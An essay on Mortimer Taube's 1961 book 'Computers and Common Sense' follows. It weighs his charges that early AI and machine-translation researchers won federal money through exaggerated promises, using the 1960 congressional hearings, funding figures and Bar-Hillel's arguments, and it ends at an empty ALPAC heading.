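# Mortimer Taube's criticism of the promises and public funding of thinking-machine research

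## Who Mortimer Taube was and what his 1961 book attacked

Mortimer Taube (1910–1965) was an American philosopher and librarian who ran a company in information retrieval (finding documents in large collections). In 1961 Columbia University Press published his short book *Computers and Common Sense: The Myth of Thinking Machines*. Taube claimed that researchers were winning public money for speculative computer projects through exaggerated promises. He also claimed that machines cannot think, translate or learn as people do. The two claims need different evidence, because the first is about what researchers told their sponsors around 1960 and the second is about machines of any date.

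### From philosophy to government documents

Taube earned a degree in philosophy at the University of Chicago in 1933, a doctorate at Berkeley in 1935, and later a certificate in librarianship, according to *Mortimer Taube*, a page in Kent State University's index of information-science pioneers. In his first book, *Causation, Freedom and Determinism* (1936), he traced the problem of cause to seventeenth-century philosophy. After some years of teaching and college library work, he joined the Library of Congress in 1944 and headed its Science and Technology Project from 1947 to 1949. In 1948 he was also a member of the Defense Department's Research and Development Board.

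Taube was also deputy chief of the Technical Information Service at the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the wartime atomic-bomb program along with its libraries and technical reports. The Kent State index, under *Atomic Energy Commission*, lists him among the people involved in the agency's information work, which included the journal *Nuclear Science Abstracts*. Research during and after the war had produced more reports than existing indexes could handle, and he spent the rest of his career on that problem.

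In 1951 or 1952 (sources differ), Taube founded Documentation Inc. with Gerald Sophar and two others. Its main product was coordinate indexing, a method that files documents under single terms and finds them by combining those terms. The company also operated a technical information center for NASA. Taube did not object to machines in general, and his company's projects, as *Documentation Incorporated* in the same index lists them, included a punched-card machine for searching subject terms. The company also carried out or proposed work on automatic dictionaries and the logic of nerve nets, which are networks of simplified model neurons. This work was close to what Taube attacked in 1961.

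Garvey (2021) calls Taube an insider in "information processing" who criticized artificial intelligence on behalf of the public good, in *New Article on History of AI Criticism*, a notice of a longer article on Taube. Taube's position gave him first-hand knowledge of federal contracting, but also a stake in where the money went, since his firm sold information services to the government. He died of a heart attack in September 1965, the year before the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) published its judgment of US machine-translation research for the agencies that had funded it.

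### Machine translation, artificial intelligence and formalization around 1960

Machine translation is the use of computers to translate text from one human language into another. People around 1960 often called it "mechanical translation". Reitwiesner (1958), in a survey that an Army research office had requested, noted that people in the United States mostly intended to use it to translate Russian scientific writing into English. A typical program looked up each Russian word in a dictionary stored on cards or magnetic tape and printed an English equivalent. The more ambitious projects also applied grammar rules to handle endings and word order.

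Even ordinary words cause trouble in machine translation. Russian *mir* can mean "peace" or "world", and Russian has no word for "the". A human translator settles such points from the sense of the passage, but a programmer had to find a rule that settled them from the written characters alone. Where the rules failed, a project could use post-editing, in which a person corrects the machine's translation. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli logician who had worked on the problem since the early 1950s, called the more ambitious goal "fully automatic high-quality translation", meaning output as good as a skilled translator's with no human editing.

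The name "artificial intelligence" was newer, dating from the mid-1950s. It covered research on programs that solve problems, play games, learn or use language in ways that would require intelligence in a person. In 1956 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon had a program that found proofs in mathematical logic, some for theorems that college students found quite hard. Their General Problem Solver, which they worked on from 1957, starts from descriptions of the present state and the goal, picks out a difference between the two, and searches for a step that reduces it. If the step does not yet apply, the program takes up the smaller problem of making it apply. The method is general in that it does not depend on any one subject, but a person first has to describe each new subject in the program's notation. *Mortimer Taube's Critique of AI* (Bardi, 2024) recounts that this program was one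 of Taube's central targets.

Work of this kind rested on formalization, which means restating a task as exact rules over symbols so that a machine can carry it out without judgment. Long division can be done this way, since a pupil who follows the steps gets the right answer without knowing what the numbers count. Choosing the right English word for *mir* had not been formalized, and perhaps could not be. According to Piero Scaruffi's summary in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, Taube held that a process can be automated only after it has been formalized. He thought it made little sense to formalize human language, because the result would be a code and not the language that people speak.

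That argument leaves open what has to be formalized. In the year Taube's book appeared, Melvin Maron, a philosopher at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, suggested analyzing language statistically. A program on Maron's plan uses counts of how often particular words appear in texts of each category to compute the most probable category for a new text. Maron had to formalize the counting and the arithmetic of probability, but not English itself. According to Scaruffi, linguists at first ignored the idea, and sorting texts into categories falls far short of translating them. Still, it was an early sign that a machine might do useful work on language without a programmer first reducing the language to a code.

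### How the government paid for research

The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency supported this research. They had done so for about a decade, mainly through translation projects, according to the preface to ALPAC's report, which Hutchins (1996) quotes. The committee estimated the spending at nearly $20 million, a figure available from the National Academies.

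The money usually took the form of a grant or a contract. The National Science Foundation usually made grants. A researcher wrote a proposal, and the foundation took advice from other scientists before paying the researcher's university toward the work. The armed services more often used contracts, under which an agency bought research from a university or a company and received technical reports. The Navy could use a contract to pay for a survey of the field as well as for work in it. For example, Bar-Hillel's *Report on the State of Machine Translation in the United States*, which also covered Britain, was the first technical report under contract NONR-2578(00) with the information systems branch of the Office of Naval Research.

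Either way, the agency committed its money before the result existed. It had to go by the applicant's reputation, any early work, and a description of what the project would find or build. One example of such a description is the set of objectives Victor Yngve published in *Mechanical Translation* for a translation group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, partly funded by the National Science Foundation. The main aim was "to find out how languages can be translated by machine". That wording assumes that they can be, but Yngve also aimed to evaluate how faithful the translations could be, how useful they would be for various purposes, and what they would cost. A skeptical sponsor would have asked for the same things. Yngve was promising inquiry more than a product, and any fair criticism of the funding has to distinguish this from a promise of working machines by a certain date.

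The agencies answered to Congress, which voted their budgets. In May 1960 the House Committee on Science and Astronautics heard witnesses on mechanical translation. Yngve testified on 11 May as the first scientific investigator on the list, and his *Mechanical Translation Research* (1960) reviewed the whole field and its progress for the members. The intelligence agencies also prepared their case. Paul Borel chaired the documentation committee of their joint United States Intelligence Board, and his memorandum of 12 May, *Machine Translation* (1960), sent the documentation committee's members the statement he was to make at the hearings. The House committee's report, *Research on Mechanical Translation* (1960), followed on 28 June and opens with the biblical story of the Tower of Babel.

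Congress was thus learning about the field partly from people whose work depended on its support. There were few other people to ask, so this need not imply bad faith. In January 1958 the National Science Foundation could identify only a dozen organizations in the field. The Army's surveyors visited seven of them, interviewed the staff and collected their literature, so even an outside review drew largely on what the researchers said about themselves.

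### The book

*Computers and Common Sense*, a 136-page book priced at $3.75, came out the year after the hearings. *College & Research Libraries* reviewed it in 1961 under the heading "Machine Translation". The reviewer found "a number of weighty subjects" in a "slender book" and observed that much of it dealt with attempts to formalize.

Taube's book has eight chapters and an addendum. The first two are "Introduction: Mechanization and Formalization" and "Possibility as a Guide to Research Activity", so Taube takes up the general question of what it takes to show that a thing is possible before he discusses any single machine. The next three are "Mechanical Translation", "Learning-Machines" and "The Claims of Linguistic Analysis". The sixth is on "Man-Machine Relations". The seventh is on the same relations in defense systems, and a chapter on the military uses of computers fits a book about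 research that the armed services were helping to pay for. The last chapter is "Meaning as a Continuum", and the addendum is titled "On Scientific Aberrations".

The book seems meant for general educated readers more than for programmers. It is short, has "common sense" in its title, and its subjects include linguistics, defense and the theory of meaning. The preface supports this reading. In a passage that Bardi quotes, Taube describes science as "an activity carried out by men, not by demigods, nor even high priests". He argues that science should have critics, as literature, the arts and religious doctrine do. People dismiss critics of the arts as sour and critics of doctrine as heretics, and the critic of science, he wrote, could expect "to be pilloried and what is worse, disregarded".

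Toward the end of the book, Taube explains that he is concerned with aberrations of the scientific enterprise in general, not with the work of individual scientists. He starts with alchemy and phrenology, which any scientist would concede are aberrations, and moves to astrology and numerology on the fringes. He then turns to enterprises with a better standing in 1961, among them psychoanalysis and public-opinion polling, and finishes with the "science" of hotel keeping. He concludes that "neither public acceptance nor academic respectability" guarantees that an enterprise is sound. That is hard to dispute, but the list cannot show that machine translation belongs on it, since many sound sciences have also had public acceptance and university chairs. Taube's case against machine translation therefore depends on the specific arguments in his earlier chapters.

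### Two claims that can come apart

In Bardi's paraphrase, Taube charged that advocates of artificial intelligence won public and institutional support by promising breakthroughs without adequate evidence, which risked diverting funds from more pressing needs to speculative research. Bardi's wording partly reflects present-day debates about responsible innovation, so it is a better guide to the general direction of Taube's complaint than to its exact terms.

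To prove the funding charge, a critic has to identify the promises, show that sponsors paid because of them, and show that the researchers lacked good grounds for them at the time. Disappointing results are not enough, because an agency may knowingly fund a project that is unlikely to succeed if success would be valuable enough. A machine that could translate Russian would have been very valuable to an intelligence service in 1960.

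Judging the claim about limits requires arguments about tasks and machines, such as the argument from formalization, and evidence of what machines turn out to do, but no evidence about money.

The charge about funding applies to early aviation, but the claim about limits does not. In the 1840s William Henson and some partners sought backing for an Aerial Transit Company, which was to carry passengers in a steam-driven aircraft. It never flew, though aircraft with other engines eventually carried passengers. Hutchins, in *Machine Translation*, a concise history of the field, describes a similar course for translation: early enthusiasm, disillusionment when the expected results did not arrive, the loss of most research funding for a decade after ALPAC, and a revival in the 1980s with new approaches and the first operational systems. The failures of the 1960s were good evidence about that decade's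 projects but much weaker evidence about machines that would work on other principles.

Suppose instead that the researchers had told their sponsors plainly that success was unlikely, the agencies had paid for modest trials on that understanding, and no computer had ever translated well. Taube's claim about limits would then look right, but he would have no grounds to accuse anyone.

The two claims are connected in one way. If machines cannot in principle translate as well as people, every promise of fully automatic high-quality translation was bound to fail. But a researcher who made such a promise on reasonable grounds would only have been mistaken.

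The words "as people do" make the claim about limits ambiguous. The publisher's description of the book has a similar phrase, about machines that "learn in the same sense as humans learn". If the claim is about output, it predicts that no machine will translate as well as a skilled translator, and a good enough machine would refute it. If it is about the process, it means only that a machine translates differently from the way a person does, and no translation, however good, could refute it. An agency that wanted Russian chemistry papers in English had reason to care mainly about the output.

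## How Taube thought an unproved claim became a funded field

Taube's book contains the parts of an explanation of how a field can win public money before anyone has shown that its aims are attainable. Researchers call a result possible because nothing rules it out, then describe it as if they had already achieved it. The reputation of science protects the work from criticism, and people treat the funding that follows as evidence that the work is sound. This order is a reconstruction, and Taube's text supports some parts better than others.

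### From "nothing forbids it" to a grant

Taube objects to the loose use of "possible" on pages 46–47 of the 1963 edition, in the chapter on learning machines. He wrote that when reputable scientists accept explanations merely because they "could be true" and nothing rules them out, science becomes "indistinguishable from superstition". Bardi compares this with Karl Popper's rule that a scientific theory must be open to refutation. The comparison fits claims about computers that have no deadline better than those that do, since a claim with a deadline can be refuted when the date passes. No failure can refute the claim that a machine will someday translate as well as a person, because its defender can always ask for more time.

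The passage is about explanations, not research proposals, but Taube seems to have meant the point to cover proposals too, since he gave a chapter (pages 9–20) to possibility as a guide to research. The point does apply to promises. Medical knowledge doesn't rule out a single drug that cures every cancer, but nobody could responsibly promise one within ten years for that reason alone. The point applies less well to modest trials, which an agency may fund to find out whether something can be done.

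The next step is mistaking a hope for an achievement. Bardi writes that Taube warned against confusing technological aspiration with scientific achievement, but this is Bardi's summary rather than a passage with a page number. Researchers can create this confusion just by naming a program after the ability they hope it will have.

Taube was most explicit about the prestige of science. On pages 122–123 he complained that "science" had come to mean important science and "scientist" to mean good scientist. He called the word "an accolade, a laurel with which an enterprise is crowned and made good". He argued that there is bad science just as there is bad poetry, and that thousands of people work in science as others work in advertising or retailing. If he was right about the word, a member of Congress who heard a project called scientific would assume it was worth funding.

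The idea that funding is then taken as proof of soundness is a reconstruction of Taube's argument. He denied that public acceptance or academic respectability guarantees anything, and a government grant is arguably a form of both. But Bardi cites no page of the book when he discusses public money.

Better evidence for a related mechanism comes from inside the field. In *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, Garvey (2018) quotes the AI scientist Hans Moravec on researchers who depended on the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). According to Moravec, their first promises had been much too optimistic, and they felt that they could not promise less in the next proposal, "so they promised more". The agency eventually felt duped and cut some contracts worth two million dollars a year to almost nothing. Moravec was describing events that ended in the early 1970s, so his account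 shows that dependence on funding could encourage exaggeration, but not that it was already doing so in 1961.

### The General Problem Solver

Taube's attack on the General Problem Solver is the best test of his account, because the program did work and its authors published how it worked. They gave it three types of goal: to transform one object into another, to reduce a difference between two objects, and to apply an operator (a permitted step) to an object. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025), a history of such programs, reproduces part of the flow chart for this procedure, which Newell and Simon called means-ends analysis.

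For example, in a small logic problem of the kind Newell and Simon used, the program has to turn the first line below into the last, using only rules that preserve truth. P, Q and R stand for any statements.

- R and (if not P, then Q)
- (if not P, then Q) and R
- (P or Q) and R
- (Q or P) and R

The program compares the first line with the last and finds that R is on the wrong side. It looks in a table for a rule that changes the order of parts, finds one that swaps the two sides of an "and", and gets the second line. Now the part in brackets has an "if" where the goal has an "or". The program finds a rule in the table that replaces "if not P, then Q" with "P or Q", which gives the third line. One more swap gives the last line. The program may also try a rule that does not fit and have to back up.

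The program produced this sequence of steps itself, which was a real achievement. But people had supplied the rules, the list of differences that mattered, and the table that connected those differences to rules.

Besides claiming that the program solved logic problems, Newell and Simon introduced it in a 1961 paper as a "program that simulates human thought", according to *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018). As evidence, they showed that the program's trace, a record of its steps, closely matched a protocol, a record of what a person said while working on the same kind of problem. They then proposed the program as a theory of human problem solving in any "task environment", meaning any subject with its own objects and permitted steps.

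The match was decent evidence about how people do logic exercises but poor evidence about how they solve problems in general, because a logic exercise comes with its objects and rules already written out. Someone with a leaking roof has to work out where the water comes in, whether to patch or replace the roof, and whether the job can wait until spring. Much of the difficulty is in deciding what the problem is, and a person had already done that before Newell and Simon's program began.

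In Bardi's account, Taube thought that the General Problem Solver's abstract rules worked in controlled settings but had little to do with the way people use context. He gives his general reason on pages 116–117, where he says that logicians abstract certain formal relations from experience. He wrote that treating the result as the sole reality was "the basic error of formalism". Garvey's 2021 article on this attack is titled *The "General Problem Solver" Does Not Exist*. The title is literally false, because the program existed and ran, but no machine existed that could take on problems in general.

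The name was technically defensible, since the search method was not tied to one subject. By 1969 George Ernst and Newell had a version working on eleven kinds of task, including river-crossing puzzles and integration in calculus, but a person still had to prepare each task for it. Readers of the technical papers could learn this, but a sponsor who knew only the name could easily have expected much more, and to that extent Taube's criticism was fair.

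### The predictions of 1958

Simon and Newell made their best-known forecasts in the journal *Operations Research* early in 1958, after presenting them to a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America, a group that Garvey describes as having deep military ties. They made four predictions for the next ten years:

- A digital computer would be "the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it from competing.
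- A digital computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
- A digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about such programs.

They also claimed that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that the range of problems these machines could handle would grow "in a visible future" until it was "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Their strongest evidence was the Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program they had written with Shaw, which had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a standard work on logic. That was remarkable for 1956, but it was nowhere near the full range of the human mind. The present tense in "machines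 that think" is a good example of what Taube meant by treating an aspiration as an achievement.

The mathematician Richard Bellman objected in the same journal that June, calling the statements "magnificent" but "not scientific writing". Simon and Newell replied that responsible scientists had a duty to warn society of developments they judged to be "only a decade off". The reply is reasonable if the judgment had good grounds. The statements were at least specific, and anyone could check in 1968 whether they had been right. By Popper's standard, that made them better claims than the vague assurances Taube complained about.

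Garvey argues that the predictions led ARPA, founded in 1958, to take an interest in artificial intelligence and to fund Simon, Newell and others at unprecedented levels. It is doubtful that the predictions directly caused this funding, because ARPA did not open its information-processing office, which became the field's main patron, until 1962. They may well have helped the field's reputation in the meantime, but Taube could not have had that office's funding in mind when he wrote his book. The public spending he could see went largely to other work, such as translation research.

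### The exchange in *Science*

In 1960 Taube argued about game-playing machines in *Science*. He was responding to *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article of 6 May by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener (1960) rejected the popular view that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and he warned that a fast machine might do harm before anyone understood what it was doing.

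Wiener's main example was a program for checkers. A simple version gives each possible move a score by adding up several features of the resulting position:

score = w₁ × (advantage in pieces) + w₂ × (freedom to move) + …

The weights w₁, w₂ and so on set how much each feature counts. A learning version stops from time to time to calculate from past games which weights would have best fitted the wins, then plays on with those weights. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such a machine could clearly beat its programmer, though it was still clumsy in the end game. In chess the machines played only "a fair amateur game". Some of his friends in the field expected master chess in 10 to 25 years, but Wiener, who was no chess expert, declined to make his own forecast.

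Taube replied in a letter that machines do not play chess at all. He argued that a person can see that a line on the board is empty, while a digital machine has to check the squares by calculation. Even if the calculation gives the same answer, he held, it is not the same as seeing. He wrote that much of the enjoyment of chess comes from such spatial relations, and so games, in the usual sense of the word, are beyond machines: "They cannot play chess any more than they can play football." He blamed the other sense of "game" on "computer enthusiasts with nothing more serious to do".

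The letter does not deny that a machine could choose good moves, so people who quote its line about football as a failed prediction have misread it. But the letter proves little, because a blind player can follow a game from spoken moves and play very well without seeing an empty line on the board. If that counts as chess, playing chess does not require seeing the board. Taube could appeal instead to enjoyment or some other experience, but then his point would be about what it is like to play and would have no bearing on how well anyone or anything plays.

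Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, also answered Wiener that year. He denied that a machine has a will of its own and held that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He had not changed his mind two decades later. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) praised another of Wiener's papers as level-headed and contrasted it with later ones such as the 1960 article. Although Samuel had built the leading example of machine learning, he was closer to Taube than to Wiener on the question of originality. His view that machines only carry out their programmers' instructions was still compatible with expecting them to beat their programmers.

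Samuel's program also weakens an argument in Taube's book. G. Jahoda, an information specialist at Esso, summarized the argument in a September 1962 review for *College & Research Libraries*. Taube thought that the rules of chess can be formalized, but that learning to play is not a formal process and therefore cannot be mechanized. He estimated that even a forty-move game would require 10<sup>120</sup> instructions.

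That number, 10<sup>120</sup>, matches the mathematician Claude Shannon's well-known estimate of how many different forty-move chess games are possible. With about a thousand ways to play each pair of moves, forty pairs give (10³)⁴⁰, or 10<sup>120</sup>. A machine would need to go through all of these games only if it played by exhaustive search. Wiener had explained in 1960 that game-playing machines instead used rough evaluations of positions, as good human players do. To make a machine learn checkers, Samuel had to formalize a procedure for adjusting weights, not skill at the game itself.

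### The replies to Taube

Jahoda was otherwise respectful but thought the book's tone raised "some doubt as to the author's detachment". Taube had partly admitted the problem in his introduction, where he excused his more devious arguments by saying that if the fox twists and turns, so must the hound. Richard Laing and Walter Reitman also reviewed the book in 1962. Reitman was a psychologist who was building computer models of thought himself.

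Paul Armer, who headed the computer sciences department at RAND, gave the fullest defense of the field. He first wrote *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines* in 1960, before Taube's book, and it reappeared in 1963 in *Computers and Thought*, edited by Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman. Armer objected to what he called "invidious comparison", which meant dismissing an early machine because it fell short of the best human performance. Few people can compose like Beethoven, but nobody concludes that most people cannot think. He preferred to treat intelligence as a continuum, on which a machine could rank low and still improve.

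This is a good answer to anyone who says that a weak chess program shows no intelligence at all, but it doesn't answer the funding charge. When researchers promise a world champion within ten years, a critic who compares their program with one is using their own standard.

Armer also admitted that publicity departments had exaggerated what computers could do. He conceded part of Taube's case but moved the blame away from the laboratories. His explanation fits some of the newspaper talk of "giant brains", but two researchers wrote the predictions of 1958 in a professional journal, and they defended them when a colleague complained.

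Armer then cited Soviet interest in intelligent machines and used the competition to ask for more American research. The argument has some force if the goal is attainable, because a rival who reaches it first may gain a great deal. But it gives no evidence that the goal is attainable, and it can make a sponsor feel that asking for such evidence is not essential. Garvey describes a later case in the early 1980s, when Feigenbaum presented a Japanese computing project as a threat to American industry and defense. The United States responded within months with two large programs, one of them a billion-dollar military effort. Garvey argues that the Japanese project had never been such a threat, because it was basic research with no commercial products planned.

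In their introduction to *Computers and Thought*, Feigenbaum and Feldman took up Armer's continuum and argued that there was no reason to suppose machines would never reach the human level, because nobody had produced any evidence or proof of an insurmountable hurdle. This was very nearly the argument Taube had objected to in his book two years earlier. The lack of a proof that something is impossible is a reason not to rule it out, but promising it requires more, such as a method that has worked on smaller cases and some reason to think it will keep working on larger ones.

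Taube made the opposite mistake. According to Jahoda, he concluded that translation and learning could not be mechanized because attempts to formalize them had failed and were unlikely to succeed. A record of failure can be a good reason to stop funding present methods, but it cannot rule out others. Taube tried to rule them out by arguing that learning is not a formal process, but Samuel's checkers player had already cast doubt on that argument.

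### What happened in chess and mathematics

Simon and Newell's ten years ran out in 1968 without a computer champion. That August, at a meeting of computer scientists in Edinburgh, a computer was playing chess with a program written mainly by Richard Greenblatt, which had beaten the philosopher and AI critic Hubert Dreyfus the year before. The Spectator's *The brain game* reported that it was succeeding, after years in which efforts to reach tournament standard had had "only middling" results. It was still far from the world title. A chess machine called Belle reached master rank in 1983, within the 10 to 25 years that Wiener's friends had allowed, a more cautious forecast that sponsors could have read in *Science* in 1960. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat IBM's Deep Blue by four games to two in 1996, but Deep Blue won the rematch in 1997, about thirty years after Simon and Newell's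 deadline.

Computers' success in games did not settle how to describe what they had done. Writing about the 1958 statements in The New York Review of Books in 1983, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, found the ambition as "absurd" as it had been twenty-five years before. He wrote that little remained to be done by the standards Simon and Newell seemed to have used, but that the prospects were very dim if words such as "judgment" and "understanding" kept their usual meanings. Taube had made the same complaint about the word "game".

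It is harder to say when the prediction about mathematics came true, because that depends on which theorems count as important. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. If that theorem counts, Simon and Newell's prediction about mathematics was off by about as many years as their prediction about chess.

Machines now play chess better than any person and prove theorems that experts had failed to prove. If Taube's claim about limits was about what machines could produce, it was wrong in both fields. His doubts about the General Problem Solver have held up better, since neither result came from adding subjects to that program one at a time. Deep Blue was built only for chess, and the AI systems that now prove theorems learned from very large amounts of data, which no program could have done on the computers of 1961.

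## Machine translation and the federal money spent on it

Machine translation is a fairer test of Taube's charge about public funding than the General Problem Solver. Federal agencies had spent millions of dollars on machine translation by the time he was writing, and the House hearings of May 1960 recorded both the accounts and the researchers' own estimates of their progress.

### The 1954 demonstration

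In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer program that translated Russian sentences into English. It used a 250-word vocabulary and six rules of syntax that Leon Dostert, a professor at Georgetown, had formulated. ALPAC reprinted some of the output in *Language and Machines* (National Academy of Sciences, 1966), including "TNT is produced from coal" and "They prepare ammonite." The English is good, but the sentences were simple or specially selected. With only 250 words, there was also little chance that a word would appear with an unexpected meaning.

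Bar-Hillel (1962), in *The Future of Machine Translation*, recalled that the demonstration proved nothing to the few experts but turned the field into "a battlefield of international prestige". Soviet scientists began their own research in 1955, using what they had learned about the demonstration.

In October 1954 the National Science Foundation gave MIT $18,700 for a year's work. In June 1956 it gave Georgetown $100,000, of which $65,000 came from the CIA. The demonstration probably helped win these grants, especially Georgetown's, but it can't be the whole explanation. CIA scientists had discussed a translating machine with an MIT researcher as early as 1951, and the foundation's first grant went to MIT, which had not staged the demonstration.

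### The accounts of 1960

The House Committee on Science and Astronautics published these figures for the five agencies that paid for the research:

| Agency | All years before fiscal 1960 | Fiscal 1960 | Planned for fiscal 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | $3,400,000 | $1,400,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Army | $109,000 | $170,000 | $225,000 |
| CIA | $315,000 | $177,000 | $922,000 |
| National Science Foundation | $1,063,300 | $325,000 | $490,000 |
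| Navy | $50,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| Total | $4,937,300 | $2,122,000 | $3,207,000 |

The Air Force provided more than two-thirds of the early money, and much of that went to equipment. Two contracts with IBM's research center totaled $1,767,000. The Air Force program centered on a ten-inch glass disk that held a Russian-English dictionary of 550,000 words. The experimental machine produced English equivalents at about 30 words a second, but a faster dictionary does not help a program choose between two meanings of the same word.

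The agencies also passed money to one another, but the total counts it only once, under the agency that supplied it. The CIA, for example, sent the National Science Foundation $305,000 to pass on to Georgetown. The committee's list of grants shows that, without the transfers, the foundation's own share of its translation grants up to June 1959 was $641,500. It had also given the University of Pennsylvania $421,800 for related work on English syntax. Together these make $1,063,300, the figure in the table. The CIA's $315,000 matches its transfers plus a supplement of $9,890 that ALPAC later listed.

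A bigger uncertainty is what counts as translation research. The table lists $50,000 for the Navy in the early years, but the committee's separate list of Navy contracts totals $416,600 because it includes work on computer memory and on machines that read print.

### What Congress heard

Alan Waterman, the foundation's director, told the committee that "the promising results obtained thus far" justified further support. In the same statement he said the problem was extremely difficult and would take years of intensive research. His colleague Burton Adkinson saw a "strong possibility" of complete automation one day, but said much more research was needed to find out whether it was possible or affordable. He described the output then available as mostly ungrammatical sequences of words and did not expect research scientists to find it useful.

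The CIA's case was more practical. Its witness, Paul Borel, gave seven reasons for support, most of them about volume and speed. Soviet scientists published about 780 million words a year, of which the United States translated 53 million, or 7 percent. A person could translate about 2,600 words a day, while a machine could print between 3,000 and 50,000 an hour. Borel also expected machine output to be more uniform than the work of contract translators, and inferred "the promise of a uniformly more accurate product". But uniform output is not necessarily more accurate, because a machine can make the same mistake every time.

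Dostert was the most ambitious witness. He compared his project to Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic, which had come before passenger jets. He proposed a national academy of language sciences with 300 to 500 staff and a budget of about $15 million a year. This annual budget was three times what the five agencies had spent on machine translation in all years before 1960, although the academy would also have worked on language teaching and dictionaries. To his credit, he asked the committee to test his system on a text chosen at random and have a chemist judge the result.

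Other researchers were much less hopeful. Pressed for a figure, Victor Yngve of MIT said that "realistically we can't reach an accuracy of 50 percent at present". He added that even 95 percent might be a poor result if the missing 5 percent was the new part. Anthony Oettinger, who led the work at Harvard, said that little "both worthwhile and correct" could yet be said about the analysis of meaning. He warned that a program could print smooth English by storing only one translation for each Russian word, and that readers would then trust it when it was wrong. Edward Cannon of the National Bureau of Standards thought the cost of storing everything a human translator draws on would be prohibitive "for many decades to come".

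The committee nevertheless concluded that the research "is a must", that Dostert's academy had considerable merit, and that the country would soon need a national translation center. But it judged existing funds sufficient.

This record makes it hard to argue that the researchers as a group deceived their sponsors. Yngve, Oettinger and Cannon all worked on federally funded projects and told Congress plainly what their programs could not do. The CIA had said since 1954 that it would accept a product far short of perfect translation if it came early. Doubts had also been public for years. Time's *Translation Trouble* reported to general readers that Bar-Hillel, in an *American Scientist* article, had found the difficulties enormous. Yngve (1964) later wrote that most of the early pioneers had appreciated these difficulties.

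Still, at least one sponsor had heard more optimistic claims. Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, wrote to Waterman that "leaders in electronic research" had assured him that unsolved technical problems need not delay a machine once the linguistic work had begun. In *Report on the State of Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1959) wrote that one of Georgetown's four research groups claimed that fully automatic high-quality translation was attainable in the near future. He offered to find printed Russian sentences that the group's program would turn into gibberish or, worse, into plausible mistakes. He wrote that researchers who would not give up this goal had "managed to fool themselves and the agencies which sponsored their research".

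Bar-Hillel, one of the field's founders, made a criticism very close to Taube's funding charge two years before Taube's book, though he thought the researchers had fooled themselves too. He had also briefed representatives of government and military agencies in person in November 1958, and the Navy had paid for his report. An agency that kept paying for full automation after that could hardly claim it had not been warned. Taube's charge fits Dostert's circle and the committee's own enthusiasm better than it fits the field as a whole.

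### Two arguments against full automation

The third chapter of Taube's book (pages 21–41) is about machine translation. As Jahoda and Scaruffi summarize it, his case against it was the argument from formalization, that exact rules can capture a code but not a living language. For example, if a company decides that "KBX" means "shipment delayed" in its telegraph code, a machine can convert the code without error because the company has fixed the meaning. Nobody fixed the meanings of the Russian word *mir* in this way. Russians use it in various circumstances, and a translator has to judge which meaning fits. Taube's main evidence that nobody could turn this judgment into rules was that earlier attempts had failed.

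Bar-Hillel's argument was more specific. He imagined a story in which a boy named John looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A program translating this into French has to choose between *stylo*, a writing pen, and *parc*, a playpen. Grammar doesn't help, because both are nouns. Warren Weaver, the mathematician whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, had suggested that a program could settle a word's meaning by examining enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel answered that this works only for a reader who understands those words. People choose the playpen because they know that a toy box fits inside one but not inside a writing pen, and the story doesn't mention either fact.

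Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually replied that someone could give the machine the facts. He thought this would require a universal encyclopedia, and that even this would not be enough. Someone who knows there are eight chairs in a room also knows there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer these facts when they need them instead of storing them all, and no one had a serious proposal for making a machine draw the right inferences at the right moment.

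He conceded that such sentences might be rare in scientific papers, but thought a person would have to check the output as long as any occurred. He also showed why early progress could mislead. If each of the twenty words in a Russian sentence has two possible translations, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves four with three options each, only 3⁴, or 81, combinations remain. Those four words are the hard ones, so the drop in combinations makes the work look closer to finished than it is.

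Margaret Masterman, who led a rival approach at Cambridge, wrote a paper to refute him, objecting that English speakers do not understand the test sentence anyway (Masterman 1959). She had a point about that sentence, since many people would say "playpen", but real texts contain other examples. In a sample that ALPAC printed from a Russian article on space biology, the Air Force's system translated the phrase for cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics". A dictionary made for biologists would have prevented that mistake, but Bar-Hillel had warned that specialized dictionaries are most dangerous when they usually work, because nobody expects the exception.

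Taube and Bar-Hillel both rejected fully automatic high-quality translation, but Bar-Hillel did not object to formalization. He devised formal descriptions of sentence structure and admired those of the linguist Noam Chomsky. His objection was that machines lacked knowledge of the world. He mostly limited his conclusion to the foreseeable future, although he sometimes went further, as when he wrote that "no existing or imaginable program" could work out the meaning of "pen" in his example sentence. In 1959 he still recommended research on machines that would learn to translate, which Taube believed could not exist. By 1962 Bar-Hillel thought talk of such machines was premature at best.

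They also differed over what could be salvaged. Bar-Hillel (1954) had argued that parts of translating a scientific paper were routine enough for a machine, and he went on recommending a partnership between a machine and a human post-editor. He opposed raw output mainly because it took longer to read. For example, a person might take two hours to translate a page that a hundred scientists then read in six minutes each. If the machine's version takes them twelve minutes each, it saves two hours of translating but adds ten hours of reading. On these figures, the machine saves time only when a page has fewer than twenty readers. This was a strong objection to using raw output for scientific journals, but less so for an intelligence agency with a single analyst waiting for the page.

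### ALPAC

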